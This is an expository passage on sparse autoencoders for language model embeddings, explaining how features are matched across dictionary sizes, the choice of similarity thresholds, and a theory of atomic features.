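# Do Atomic Features in Language Model Embeddings Persist Across Dictionary Sizes? Measurement and Evidence

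## Embeddings, sparse autoencoders and what is meant by an atomic feature

Language models represent text as vectors, long lists of numbers that mean little individually. Interpretability researchers try to describe these vectors in terms of features, which are properties of the text such as "mentions tennis" or "is a question". A common tool for this is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small neural network that learns a large set of directions, called its dictionary, and reconstructs each vector as a weighted sum of a few of them. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, and features found by an SAE with 4,000 directions may not appear in one with 100,000. If they do, that is some reason to think they reflect the language model rather than the choice of dictionary size.

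### Text embeddings and token activations

A text embedding is a single vector that a model uses to represent a whole text. Texts with similar meanings get similar vectors, so a search engine can find relevant documents by comparing a query's vector with the documents' vectors. In *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used an OpenAI embedding model to turn the abstracts of about 425,000 astrophysics and computer science papers into vectors of 1,536 numbers each. They were among the first to train sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on text embeddings.

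Most SAE research uses token activations instead of text embeddings. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words), and each of its layers produces a vector, called an activation, for every token. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) collected activations from one layer of GPT-2 small and one layer of GPT-4, using stretches of 64 tokens. Each stretch therefore produced 64 vectors, whereas an embedding model would have produced one.

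A feature of a token activation can be as local as "this is the word 'the', in mathematical prose", while an embedding has to summarize a whole abstract. The available tests also differ. Later computation in the model uses a token activation, so a researcher can delete a feature and see how the model's predictions change. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) did this in *Towards Monosemanticity* with a feature for Arabic script, and the model got worse at predicting Arabic text. No later layer uses an embedding, so O'Neill and colleagues instead changed the strength of a feature and looked at how the search results changed. A result about token activations may therefore not hold for embeddings, and vice versa.

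### The linear representation hypothesis

Single coordinates of these vectors make poor features. Bricken and colleagues describe one neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. The usual remedy is to look for directions, that is, weighted combinations of coordinates. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that a model's vector is a sum of such directions, one for each feature present in the text. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, write it as

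$$f(x) = z_1(x)\,a_1 + z_2(x)\,a_2 + \cdots + z_M(x)\,a_M = A\,z(x).$$

Here $x$ is a text, $f(x)$ is its vector of $d$ numbers, and $M$ is the total number of features. Feature $i$ has direction $a_i$, and $z_i(x)$ measures how strongly that feature is present in $x$. Their example is the headline "Djokovic Overwhelms Nadal for the Wimbledon Title", which a handful of features describe: tennis, Novak Djokovic, Rafael Nadal, a championship match, an event in England, and a decisive victory. Every other $z_i$, such as those for cats and algebraic geometry, is zero.

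Those zeros make it possible to recover the features from the vector. The length $d$ is typically a few thousand and $M$ is supposed to be far larger, so without the zeros, many combinations of features would generally give the same vector. If no text uses more than $K$ features, for some small $K$, the right combination can be recovered. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, prove that a length on the order of $K^2 \log M$ is enough, even if a simple linear probe has to recover each feature, and that the length can't be much smaller. Because the required length grows only with the logarithm of $M$, the number of features can grow exponentially with the length of the vector.

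The same work separates two vectors that are easy to confuse. The representation vector $a_i$ is what feature $i$ adds to $f(x)$. The probe vector $b_i$ is what a reader multiplies $f(x)$ by to measure feature $i$, and the measurement comes out as

$$\langle b_i, f(x)\rangle = \sum_j z_j(x)\,\langle b_i, a_j\rangle.$$

To measure "cat" without interference from "happy", the probe for "cat" must be nearly perpendicular to the direction for "happy", but the directions for "cat" and "happy" need not be perpendicular to each other. Two separate features can therefore point in fairly similar directions, which makes it harder to judge from geometry alone whether a direction is a mixture of features.

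The hypothesis is still unproven. Bricken and colleagues finished their study more confident in some version of it, but they also allow that some features may be curved surfaces of several dimensions. Such a surface might have no single correct description as a finite list of directions.

### How a TopK autoencoder works

An SAE is an attempt to find $A$ and $z$ when both are unknown. The TopK version goes back to Makhzani and Frey (2013), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, and Gao and colleagues scaled it up to a dictionary of 16 million directions for GPT-4. Write $v$ for the vector to be rebuilt. The SAE computes

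$$\hat z = \mathrm{TopK}_k\big(\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\mathrm{enc}}(v - b))\big), \qquad \hat v = W_{\mathrm{dec}}\,\hat z + b.$$

The encoder $W_{\mathrm{enc}}$ subtracts a fixed offset $b$ from the input vector, then gives every direction in the dictionary a score. ReLU sets negative scores to zero. TopK keeps the $k$ largest scores and sets the rest to zero. The decoder $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$ then multiplies each remaining score by its direction, sums the results and adds the offset back. For example, if a dictionary has five directions with scores of 0.9, 0.1, 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2, and $k$ is 2, the rebuilt vector is 0.9 times direction one, plus 0.6 times direction three, plus $b$. Training adjusts all the weights to make the squared error $\lVert v - \hat v\rVert^2$ small across millions of vectors. No one specifies in advance what the features should represent. After training, a person or another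 language model labels each feature by reading the texts on which it is most active.

A learned feature has a direction, which is its column of $W_{\mathrm{dec}}$, and an activation, which is its entry in $\hat z$ and varies from text to text.

The researcher sets an SAE's dictionary size, $m$, which is the total number of directions it has, and its sparsity, $k$, which is the most it can use for any one input. Peng and colleagues trained SAEs with $m$ from 512 to 131,072, doubling it each time and raising $k$ from 32 to 128 as $m$ grew. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes $m$, which is a setting, from the unknown number of features in the model.

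Reconstruction error can't be used to find the right $m$, because a larger dictionary generally reconstructs better whether or not its features are the right ones. Gao and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which an SAE with $k = 1$ and an infinitely large dictionary could give every possible vector its own direction. It would reconstruct the vectors perfectly but show nothing about their structure.

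A poorly chosen $k$ can also distort the features an SAE learns. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025) find that an SAE merges features that tend to occur together when $k$ is too low, and that it also learns mixtures when $k$ is too high. They judge that $k$ is too low in most commonly used SAEs. The three SAEs that O'Neill and colleagues mainly studied had 3,072, 6,144 and 9,216 directions, with $k$ set to 16, 32 and 64, so a difference between them could come from either the dictionary size or $k$.

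Bricken and colleagues used an older method without a fixed $k$. They penalised the sum of the activations during training (an L1 penalty), so the number of active features depended on training and varied from input to input.

### Three senses of "atomic"

Researchers use "atomic" for the basic features that they hope to find, but they do not all mean the same thing by it.

In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) use "atomic" to mean indivisible. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique (no other set would do as well), complete (no needed feature is missing) and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones). A set can have some of these properties without the others. For example, a small dictionary might contain only indivisible features and still miss most of what the model represents.

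Peng and colleagues define an atom as a member of one particular dictionary, the matrix $A$ and features $z$ of the hypothesis above, which has $M$ directions and uses at most $K$ of them for any text. They prove, under assumptions about how varied the texts are, that no exact dictionary can represent every text with fewer than $K$ features, and that any exact dictionary with fewer than $M$ directions needs at least $2K$ features for some texts. A feature is atomic in this sense because it belongs to the most economical exact description, even if its meaning is not simple. For example, "Wimbledon final" can be divided into simpler concepts, but it could count as an atom if that description gave it its own direction.

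Leask and colleagues also supply a practical test that amounts to a third sense, in which a feature is atomic if a further SAE cannot decompose it. They trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first, and it split a feature for "Einstein" into "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person", among others. Anyone can measure atomicity in this sense, but the second SAE has a dictionary size too, so the test reintroduces the dependence on dictionary size that it was meant to settle. The test can also disagree with economy of description, because two separate atoms may have similar directions, and a second SAE could find a shared component in them and represent each as a mixture.

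### Feature splitting and its two readings

Feature splitting happens when several narrower learned features replace one broad feature as the dictionary grows. Bricken and colleagues named it in 2023 and gave an example that later papers often repeat. They trained a series of SAEs on a one-layer language model with 512 neurons, increasing the dictionary size while holding the penalty fixed. Some of the training text contained base64, which represents arbitrary computer data as letters, digits and a couple of symbols.

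The dictionary with 512 directions had one base64 feature, which seemed to activate on every token of base64 strings. The dictionary with 4,096 directions had three, which together activated on the same tokens. One activated mostly on letters and another mostly on digits. The third was hard to interpret until the researchers noticed that it tended to activate on the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. This feature responded to base64 that encodes ordinary readable text (ASCII). The dictionary with 16,384 directions had many more base64 features. In mathematical and scientific text, features both split and merged from one size to the next, so the pattern was not always a tree.

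Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited size would return an idealised set of "true features", many of them packed closely together. A small dictionary has too few directions for all of them, so it returns a coarse summary. On this reading, the narrow features are the model's real features, and the single base64 feature was an average of them.

They had some evidence that the fine distinctions matter to the model. Its tokenizer joins neighbouring digits into a single token, so a token made of digits is followed by something other than a digit, and the digit feature accordingly lowered the predicted probability of digits. Likewise, a narrow feature for "the" in machine-learning text favoured continuations such as "dataset" and "classifier", while the broad mathematical one favoured "denominator" and "theorem". The word "unlimited" is a problem, however, because the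 infinite dictionary that Gao and colleagues describe contains no idealised set. If true features exist, dictionary size alone cannot single them out.

Demian Till (2024), in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, argued for the opposite reading, in which the split features are composites of simpler true features. He argued that training can reward an SAE for learning composites. Suppose a model has three true features, two of which are common and often occur together, while the third is rare. An SAE with three directions could learn one for each feature, or it could learn the first alone, the second alone, and the pair together. When both common features are present, the second arrangement needs only one active direction instead of two. If the pressure towards sparsity is strong and the third feature is rare enough, the SAE will learn the composite and drop the third feature. A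 fourth direction may not help, because the SAE may use it for the same pair in different proportions.

Leask and colleagues use coloured shapes as an example. A dictionary can represent three colours and three shapes with six features, two of which are active for any coloured shape. A larger dictionary can instead have a feature for each of the nine combinations, such as "blue square", so that only one is active at a time. This makes the representation sparser, but the dictionary no longer has a separate feature for blue.

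On Till's reading, the model represents "the word 'the'", "mathematical prose" and "topology" separately, and a wide SAE combines them into one feature. Bricken and colleagues had seen this possibility and conceded that their penalty might favour sparsity too strongly. They still expected the combined feature to be partly real, because a model that only added "what follows 'the'" to "what occurs in physics" would make less precise predictions than one with a dedicated feature for "the" in physics.

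Split features cluster in similar directions, which is what first drew attention to splitting. Bricken and colleagues attribute this to the features' similar effects on the model's output, while Till attributes it to a component the features share. The clustering alone cannot show which explanation is right. Till's post argues for the second and proposes testing it by penalising similarity between directions during training, to see whether the composite features disappear. One reader tried a quick version on a one-layer model and reported a reconstruction score of 0.828, against 0.846 without the penalty, at about the same sparsity. This suggests that directions can be made dissimilar with little loss in reconstruction, but not that they are the simpler features Till had in mind.

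Peng and colleagues also find composites, which they call molecules, but attribute them to too small a budget, in dictionary size or in $k$, and expect them to break up into atoms as the budget grows. In the accounts of Till and of Leask and colleagues, a larger dictionary instead makes room for more composites. The accounts therefore disagree about what should happen to a feature such as "base64" or "blue", which a small SAE has already found, when the dictionary grows. Finer features might replace it permanently, combinations might replace it, or it might persist, returning if it is lost for a while.

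## How a feature is matched across dictionary sizes

To test whether a feature such as "base64" survives in a larger dictionary, researchers first need a criterion for recognizing it there. SAEs number their features arbitrarily, so feature 108 of one SAE has no connection with feature 108 of another. Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* that shuffling an SAE's features doesn't change the function it computes. Labels don't help much either, because two labels may describe the same feature in different words. Researchers therefore compare features numerically, by their directions or by the inputs on which they activate.

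### From two dictionaries to a count

Peng and colleagues take a small SAE and a larger one trained on the same embeddings, and scale every decoder vector in both to length one. The dot product of two such vectors is their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If $u_i$ is a direction of the small SAE and $v_j$ a direction of the large one, the result is a grid of numbers

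$$C_{ij} = \langle u_i, v_j\rangle$$

with a row for each small feature and a column for each large one. Comparing a dictionary of 4,096 with one of 131,072 takes about 537 million cosines, and Peng and colleagues compute all of them. They keep the sign, so a direction that points the opposite way is not a match. This is reasonable for an SAE whose activations can't be negative, since it can only add a direction and never subtract it.

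Every pair whose cosine similarity is at least a threshold $t$, 0.7 by default, is then a candidate match. A feature in the smaller dictionary may have no candidates, one or several, and two such features may share a candidate, so a further rule decides which pairs count as matches. Each comparison returns the set of features in the smaller dictionary that have a match.

Peng and colleagues repeat this for every larger SAE they trained. A feature from the SAE of size 4,096 goes through five comparisons, one for each doubling up to 131,072. Each one is directly between the small SAE and a larger one; they don't follow a feature from 4,096 to 8,192 and then from there to 16,384. If $S_\ell$ is the set of small features with a match in larger SAE number $\ell$, the persistent features are those in every set:

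$$S_{\text{persistent}} = S_1 \cap S_2 \cap \cdots \cap S_s.$$

The reported percentage divides the size of this set by the size of the small dictionary, counting features that never activate.

Taking the intersection is a strict test. If each of five comparisons independently removed 10% of the features, only 59% would be left ($0.9^5$). A feature that had no match at 16,384 but had one again at 32,768 would not count as persistent. The test also gets easier in at least one way as the small dictionary gets bigger, because its features have to pass fewer comparisons, from eight for the SAE of size 512 down to one for the SAE of size 65,536.

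### Four matching rules on one example

The rule for choosing pairs can change the number of matched features a lot. Here are made-up cosines between four features from the small dictionary, s1 to s4, and four from the large one, l1 to l4.

| | l1 | l2 | l3 | l4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | .95 | .10 | .05 | .00 |
| s2 | .05 | .75 | .72 | .10 |
| s3 | .05 | .74 | .20 | .10 |
| s4 | .00 | .71 | .15 | .10 |

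At a threshold of 0.7, the five candidate pairs are s1 with l1, s2 with l2, s2 with l3, s3 with l2, and s4 with l2.

The simplest rule, nearest neighbour, pairs each small feature with the most similar large feature and counts the pair as a match if their cosine is at least 0.7. Here s1 pairs with l1 and the other three pair with l2, so all four small features have a match. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* to compare SAEs of equal size. The rule takes little compute and evaluates each feature independently, but it allows many-to-one matches. If the large dictionary has a single direction where the small one had three, counting all three as having survived seems generous.

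Hungarian assignment, named after the algorithm that computes it, pairs each feature in the small dictionary with a different feature in the large one so that the total cosine is as large as possible. The best assignment here pairs s1 with l1, s2 with l3, s3 with l2 and s4 with l4, for a total of 2.51. The cosine of s2 with l3 is 0.03 lower than with l2, its closest match, but pairing s2 with l3 leaves l2 for s3. Applying the threshold after the assignment removes the pair of s4 and l4, whose cosine is 0.10, and leaves three matches.

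Maximum matching applies the threshold first, then finds the largest subset of the five candidate pairs in which no feature appears twice. A pair that passes at 0.71 counts the same as one that passes at 0.95. The largest subset again has three pairs, but two different subsets reach that size because either s3 or s4 can be matched with l2.

Peng and colleagues use maximum matching for their main results, so these ties affect which features they call persistent. Suppose s3 and s4 have the same single candidate match in each of two larger SAEs. If s3 is matched both times, it is persistent, but if each is matched once, neither is. They keep the features in their original order and always use the same matching routine, which makes the result reproducible but not unique. The count of persistent features can be too low but not too high, because every counted feature has a partner in every larger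 SAE, and different choices among the ties might reveal more such features.

Exclusive matching accepts a pair only if each feature passes the threshold with the other and with nothing else. In the example, s2 has two candidates and l2 has three, leaving only the pair s1 and l1, so the count falls to one.

The survival rate of the same four features is therefore 100%, 75% or 25%, depending on the rule. Raising the threshold also changes the rate.

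| Threshold | Nearest neighbour | Hungarian, then threshold | Maximum | Exclusive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| 0.73 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.745 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.80 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

At 0.745 the exclusive count goes up, because no other pair containing s2 or l2 still passes the threshold. Peng and colleagues note that lowering the threshold can reduce the number of exclusive matches, but never the number of maximum matches. The Hungarian count at 0.745 is lower than the maximum because the assignment matches l2 with s3, at a similarity of 0.74, and the threshold then discards that pair. A Hungarian count can fall short of the largest possible number of matches because the assignment maximises total similarity, not the number of pairs that pass.

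The choice between nearest neighbour and Hungarian assignment has made little difference in tests on SAEs of the same size. Paulo and Belrose found essentially the same share of matched features with either method. Gerasimov and colleagues compared the two sets of matched features and found an overlap of 0.978, where 1 would mean identical sets. The choice may matter more when one dictionary is much larger than the other, because feature splitting is likely to make competition between candidates more common.

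Suppose that a larger SAE replaces "base64" with three narrower features, each with a cosine of 0.72 to the old one. Unless another feature from the smaller SAE takes all three, nearest neighbour, Hungarian assignment and maximum matching will each find a match for "base64", even though it has split. Exclusive matching will not, but it can also miss a feature that has persisted. If "base64" survives almost unchanged at 0.98, and the larger SAE also learns a feature for base64 digits at 0.71, exclusive matching rejects the 0.98 match because "base64" has a second possible partner. Exclusive pairs never reuse a feature, so there can't be more of them than pairs in a maximum matching. Reporting both counts, as Peng and colleagues do, shows how much of a result depends on features with more than one possible partner.

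### Features that survive and features that are new

All of these counts start from the small dictionary. Leask and colleagues start from the large one. They take each large feature, find its highest cosine with any small feature, and call it novel if

$$\max_i C_{ij} < \theta,$$

where $\theta$ is their threshold. Otherwise they call it a reconstruction feature, meaning that it represents information the small SAE already has in some form. In the example this means reading down the columns instead of along the rows. The highest values are .95, .75, .72 and .10, so l4 is new and the other three are not. Under nearest neighbour, then, every small feature has survived and a quarter of the large dictionary is new.

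With realistic sizes the two answers are much further apart. Even if all 4,096 features of a small SAE had their own partners in an SAE of size 131,072, at least 126,976 features, or 97% of the large dictionary, would have no partner. "Most features of the small SAE persist" and "most features of the large SAE are new" can both be true, and evidence for one is not evidence against the other. (Having no partner is also a weaker condition than being novel in the sense of Leask and colleagues, since a large feature can resemble a small one that already has a different partner.)

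Neither count detects splitting well. With the three narrower base64 features at 0.72, the small feature counts as surviving and none of the large ones counts as new. To see what happened, one has to look at all the candidate pairs together. Leask and colleagues connect every small and large feature whose cosine passes the threshold, and treat each connected group as a unit that they can swap from one SAE to the other. The example has one pair, s1 with l1, and one group of three small features and two large ones. A group with one small feature and several large ones suggests splitting. A large feature connected to several small ones, such as l2, suggests that the larger SAE may have combined them, as in "blue square", and Leask and colleagues do find large features of this kind.

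### Directions and activations

Two features with the same direction do not have to activate on the same texts, because activation depends on the encoder. Peng and colleagues therefore also match features by activation. They run both SAEs on the same $N$ texts, record activations $a_n$ for one feature and $b_n$ for the other, and compute the Pearson correlation

$$r = \frac{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)(b_n-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_n (a_n-\bar a)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_n (b_n-\bar b)^2}},$$

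where the bars denote averages. It is 1 if the two activations rise and fall exactly together, even at different scales, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Texts on which neither feature is active count like any others. The rest of the procedure is the same, with $r$ in place of the cosine.

This takes a lot of computation because every feature now has a list of about 89 million activations. Peng and colleagues compress each list to 512 numbers, use these to shortlist 32 possible partners per feature in each direction, compute the exact correlations only for the shortlist, and keep the best five. The shortlist can miss a true partner, so each comparison gives a lower bound on the number of matches a full search would find. Unlike the cosine, which depends only on the two SAEs, the correlation also depends on the texts used.

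Leask and colleagues match features by direction rather than by activation, partly because directions take less computation to compare and partly because they capture what a feature does to the reconstruction. They compared the two kinds of similarity for SAEs of sizes 768 and 1,536 trained on GPT-2. Among pairs whose directions had a cosine similarity above 0.5, a linear relationship between the two measures explained 87% of the variation (R² = 0.87). This is good support for using directions as a stand-in for activations, but it comes from two small dictionaries of token activations, one twice the size of the other. A trend over many pairs also doesn't guarantee that a particular pair with a cosine of 0.75 will have similar activations. In the embedding SAEs of Peng and colleagues, fewer features of the size-4,096 dictionaries persist when matched by activation than when matched by direction.

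Feature absorption is one way for the two to come apart. A larger SAE might keep the direction for "base64" but stop using it on digits, because a narrower feature has taken those over. The direction still matches perfectly, while the correlation drops. How far it drops is easy to work out if the features are simply on or off. Say the small feature is on for 10% of texts and its counterpart for only half of those. The correlation is then

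$$r = \frac{0.05 - 0.10 \times 0.05}{\sqrt{0.10 \times 0.90}\,\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95}} \approx 0.69,$$

just below the threshold. For rare features $r$ is close to the square root of the share of cases kept. A correlation of 0.7 thus allows a feature to lose nearly half of its cases and still match, so activation matching catches severe absorption and misses the milder kind.

The opposite can also happen, with activations that agree and directions that don't. Peng and colleagues give an identity for a parent feature $i$ that is active whenever its child $j$ is, such as "music" and "jazz":

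$$z_i a_i + z_j a_j = (z_i + \lambda z_j)\,a_i + z_j\,(a_j - \lambda a_i).$$

Both sides add up to the same vector for any $\lambda \ge 0$, with the same features active on the same texts, but the direction for "jazz" on the right has some of "music" subtracted from it. If the original two directions are perpendicular, the cosine between the two "jazz" directions is $1/\sqrt{1+\lambda^2}$, which falls below 0.7 once $\lambda$ passes about 1.02. Two SAEs could then have "jazz" features that are active on exactly the same texts but don't match by direction.

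Paulo and Belrose compute one Hungarian assignment from the decoder vectors and another from the encoder vectors, which help determine when each feature activates, without running the SAEs on any text. A feature counts as shared only if both assignments give it the same partner, with a cosine of at least 0.7 in each. Peng and colleagues take their threshold from this work but apply it only to decoder directions, so their test is looser.

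### Where the threshold of 0.7 comes from

Paulo and Belrose chose 0.7 after looking at the similarities between two SAEs that differed only in their random seed. Each had 32,768 features and was trained on the output of one feedforward layer in Pythia 160M, a small open language model. The similarities between partners formed two peaks, one for close counterparts and one for features that were paired only because the Hungarian algorithm pairs every feature. In the study's preprint, Paulo and Belrose (2025) report an average similarity of 0.72 where the encoder and decoder assignments agreed on the partner and 0.33 where they did not.

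Paulo and Belrose's examples illustrate the scale. At 0.97, the labels for both features describe adverbs of frequency such as "often". At 0.75, both describe percent signs. At 0.44, one label describes abbreviations in legal citations and the other describes punctuation marks. These examples don't test the cut-off, because Paulo and Belrose chose them to make the contrast clear. Below 0.7, they looked for pairs with a good label for one feature and a poor one for the other.

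The two peaks justify a threshold somewhere between them, but not 0.7 specifically. The midpoint of the two averages is about 0.53. A threshold of 0.7 is close to the average of the good group, so it probably rejects a fair number of pairs on which the encoder and decoder agree. In a study of how much SAEs differ between seeds, this errs towards finding differences.

The two peaks may also be less distinct when the dictionaries differ in size, because splitting and combining would produce features that partly resemble the old ones. Leask and colleagues compared each feature of their size-1,536 SAE with those of the size-768 one and plotted its highest cosine similarity. The plot showed a cluster at high similarity and a long tail below it. One pair in the cluster, with a similarity of 0.99, activated strongly on the same inputs and had similar effects on the model's predictions. The tail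 included a feature for the phrase "make sure", whose nearest counterparts had similarities of about 0.3.

Leask and colleagues arrived at 0.7 by a different method, as part of their procedure for moving features between SAEs. They added the features of the size-1,536 SAE to the size-768 SAE one at a time and measured whether the reconstruction error rose or fell. An SAE's output is a sum of its features' contributions, so a new feature should reduce the error if it supplies missing information, and increase it if it duplicates information that is already there. Features whose highest cosine similarity to any feature in the smaller SAE was below 0.7 tended to reduce the error, while those above 0.7 tended to increase it.

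A simple calculation gives nearly the same number. Suppose a large feature would add a vector of length $f$, and the small SAE already reconstructs the part of it along the nearest small direction, which has cosine $c$ with the feature. The missing part contributes $f^2(1-c^2)$ to the squared error. Adding the whole feature removes this error but counts the part along the small direction twice, which contributes $f^2c^2$. The addition therefore reduces the error only if $c^2 < 1-c^2$, which means $c$ is below 0.707.

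However, when Leask and colleagues repeated the experiment on two SAEs from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 models, the change from helpful to harmful came at about 0.4, so they used that threshold instead. These SAEs had dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 features. The calculation assumes that only one feature in the small SAE overlaps with the new one, which may explain the difference. If several do, the highest single cosine understates how much of the new feature the small SAE already covers. For example, three perpendicular features in the small SAE, each with a cosine of 0.41 to the new one, would together cover half of its squared length, enough to make adding it pointless. The experiment can't distinguish this from other explanations, but it does show that a threshold that works for one model may not work for another.

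No one has calibrated the threshold for text embeddings in this way. Peng and colleagues instead repeated their analysis at thresholds of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. Gerasimov and colleagues took their threshold of 0.7 from Leask and colleagues, and also tested other values on several types of SAE trained on GPT-2. Raising the threshold lowered the share of features that recurred across seeds for every type, but did not change how the types ranked. This suggests that comparisons made at one threshold are more reliable than any single percentage.

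### What the threshold lets through

A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to an angle of about 45.6 degrees, roughly halfway between identical and perpendicular. The squared cosine is 0.49, so slightly more than half of one direction's squared length can be perpendicular to the direction it matches. The following values are calculated from geometry, not measured.

| Threshold | Largest angle between matching directions | Most perpendicular atoms in an equal mix that matches each of them | Lowest cosine between two matches of one feature |
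|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 66.4° | 6 | −0.68 |
| 0.5 | 60.0° | 4 | −0.50 |
| 0.6 | 53.1° | 2 | −0.28 |
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 2 | −0.02 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 1 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 1 | 0.62 |

The third column matters most for atomic features. An equal mix of $n$ perpendicular atoms has a cosine of $1/\sqrt{n}$ with each of them. For two atoms this is 0.707, just enough to count as a match. If a small SAE has a composite feature for "tennis" and "England" in equal parts, and a larger SAE has a separate feature for each, the composite matches both. A count of persistent features can therefore include the composite even though the larger SAE has split it.

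Unequal mixtures also pass at a threshold of 0.7. If the composite is $w$ parts tennis and $\sqrt{1-w^2}$ parts England, one of these two numbers is always at least 0.707, so any positive mixture of two perpendicular atoms matches at least one of them. Exclusive matching rules out few of these mixtures, because both atoms pass only when $w$ is between 0.700 and 0.714. Outside that range, the composite matches only one of its two atoms and looks like a clean match. Raising the threshold to 0.8 excludes the more even mixtures, those whose smaller part is above 0.6, so the results of Peng and colleagues at 0.8 are more informative about atoms than those at 0.7.

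Atoms don't have to be perpendicular. If two atoms have cosine $\rho$, an equal mix of them has cosine $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$ with each. At a threshold of 0.8, the mix matches both atoms if $\rho$ is at least 0.28. Related features such as "tennis" and "Wimbledon" could plausibly be that close, so raising the threshold is least effective at excluding mixtures of related atoms.

The last column of the table concerns the repeated comparisons, in which Peng and colleagues compare each larger SAE with the small one but not the larger SAEs with each other. A feature in the small SAE can have two matches that are each 45.6 degrees from it on opposite sides. The matches are then about 91 degrees apart, with a cosine of $2 \times 0.7^2 - 1 = -0.02$. A feature could therefore in principle be persistent while its counterparts at sizes 8,192 and 131,072 are nearly orthogonal. The threshold for matching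 the original feature would have to be at least 0.92 to guarantee that any two counterparts match each other at 0.7. Most counterparts are presumably much closer to each other than in this worst case, but the count of persistent features alone can't confirm it.

Coincidence is much less of a worry, at least for random directions. Gemini-embedding-2, one of the two models Peng and colleagues study, produces vectors of 3,072 numbers. The cosine between two random directions in that many dimensions is typically around $1/\sqrt{3072}$, or 0.018. The best of 131,072 random directions should stay below about

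$$\sqrt{\frac{2\ln 131{,}072}{3072}} \approx 0.09,$$

and even the best of all 537 million pairs between dictionaries of 4,096 and 131,072 should only reach about 0.11.

But SAEs trained on the same data will put their features where the data are, so real directions are not random. If many features lie in the same few dimensions, accidental matches become likely. In ten dimensions, two random directions have a cosine of 0.7 or more about 0.8% of the time. If 500 features of a large SAE all lay in the same ten dimensions, a small SAE's feature in those dimensions would have a 98% chance of matching at least one of them by luck.

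A better control is an SAE trained on a model with random weights. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs from different seeds on a randomly weighted GPT-2 and on the trained GPT-2. Over a wide range of matching thresholds, a large group of the trained model's features recurred in nearly every run, while for the random model this group collapsed. Matching at 0.7 therefore detects something that depends on what the language model has learned and that SAE training alone does not produce. Automatically generated labels did not reliably distinguish the two models, because features from the random model could also score well on tests of how accurately a label predicts when its feature activates.

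## The theoretical case for persistence and its tests on artificial data

Matching can show that two SAEs share features, but it doesn't explain why they should. Peng and colleagues prove that, under strong assumptions, an SAE of any size learns the atoms that are most common in its training texts, and a larger SAE learns the same atoms plus some rarer ones. Common atoms should then appear in every dictionary above a certain size. However, the proof guarantees far fewer persistent features than real SAEs have.

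### Dictionaries in which every vector has one description

In their theory, Peng and colleagues define an $(m,k)$-dictionary as a set $B$ of $m$ directions and a rule $u$ that gives each text its activations. No activation is negative, and at most $k$ are above zero. They call $k$ the description length. In an SAE, $m$ is the dictionary size and $k$ is the sparsity.

The directions must also satisfy the lower restricted isometry property. For some fixed $\gamma$ between 0 and 1,

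$$\lVert Bv\rVert \ge \gamma\,\lVert v\rVert \quad\text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2k \text{ nonzero entries.}$$

This property means that no combination of $2k$ or fewer directions comes close to cancelling out. The limit is $2k$ because two descriptions that each use up to $k$ directions have a difference that uses up to $2k$. If two different descriptions gave the same vector, their difference would cancel exactly, which the property rules out, so the descriptions can be told apart.

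The property also limits how similar any two directions can be. If they have cosine $\rho$, subtracting one from the other leaves a vector of length $\sqrt{2-2\rho}$, while $v = (1,-1)$ has length $\sqrt 2$, so $\rho$ can't exceed $1-\gamma^2$. With $\gamma = 0.5$, no two directions can have a cosine above 0.75.

The theory assumes only that the atoms form such a dictionary, with $M$ directions and description length $K$, and that they describe every text's vector exactly. This assumption is its version of the linear representation hypothesis.

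### Why an exact description is rigid

Theorem 1 compares the atoms with any rival dictionary that also reproduces the vector of every text exactly. It has three parts:

- A rival can't have a description length below $K$, however many directions it has.
- A rival with fewer than $M$ directions must have a description length of at least $2K$.
- A rival with exactly $M$ directions and description length $K$ is the atomic dictionary itself, perhaps with its directions in a different order.

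Peng and colleagues illustrate this with someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day and coins the word "sidewalktree". The new word saves space in the dictionary and shortens the daily description. But describing a tree that stands alone now takes two words, "sidewalktree" and "nosidewalk", where "tree" would have been enough. A sidewalk without a tree would need another word, because activations can't be negative. The composite word is therefore efficient only if trees and sidewalks always appear together.

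The theorem therefore requires the texts to be varied, a condition called richness. For any set of $K$ atoms, the activations of the texts that use only those atoms must not all fall within a finite number of lower-dimensional subspaces. With $K=2$, richness would fail if "tree" and "sidewalk" appeared only in proportions of 1:1 or 2:1, since all the texts using just those two atoms would lie on two lines. The condition covers even sets of atoms that make no sense together, and with 4,096 atoms and $K=8$ there are about $2\times10^{24}$ sets. No finite collection of texts is rich when $K$ is at least 2, because a finite number of lines can cover any finite number of points. Theorem 1 therefore applies to an idealised space of possible texts, not to any actual corpus.

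The first part of the theorem holds because, by richness, the texts that use a given set of $K$ atoms fill a $K$-dimensional space, which fewer than $K$ directions can't span. The proof of the second part starts by writing each atom as a combination of the rival's directions. If the rival's description length is below $2K$, then any $K$ atoms together use fewer than $2K$ of its directions, since some texts contain all of those atoms at once. Peng and colleagues show that this is enough to give every atom a direction of its own, so the rival has at least $M$ directions.

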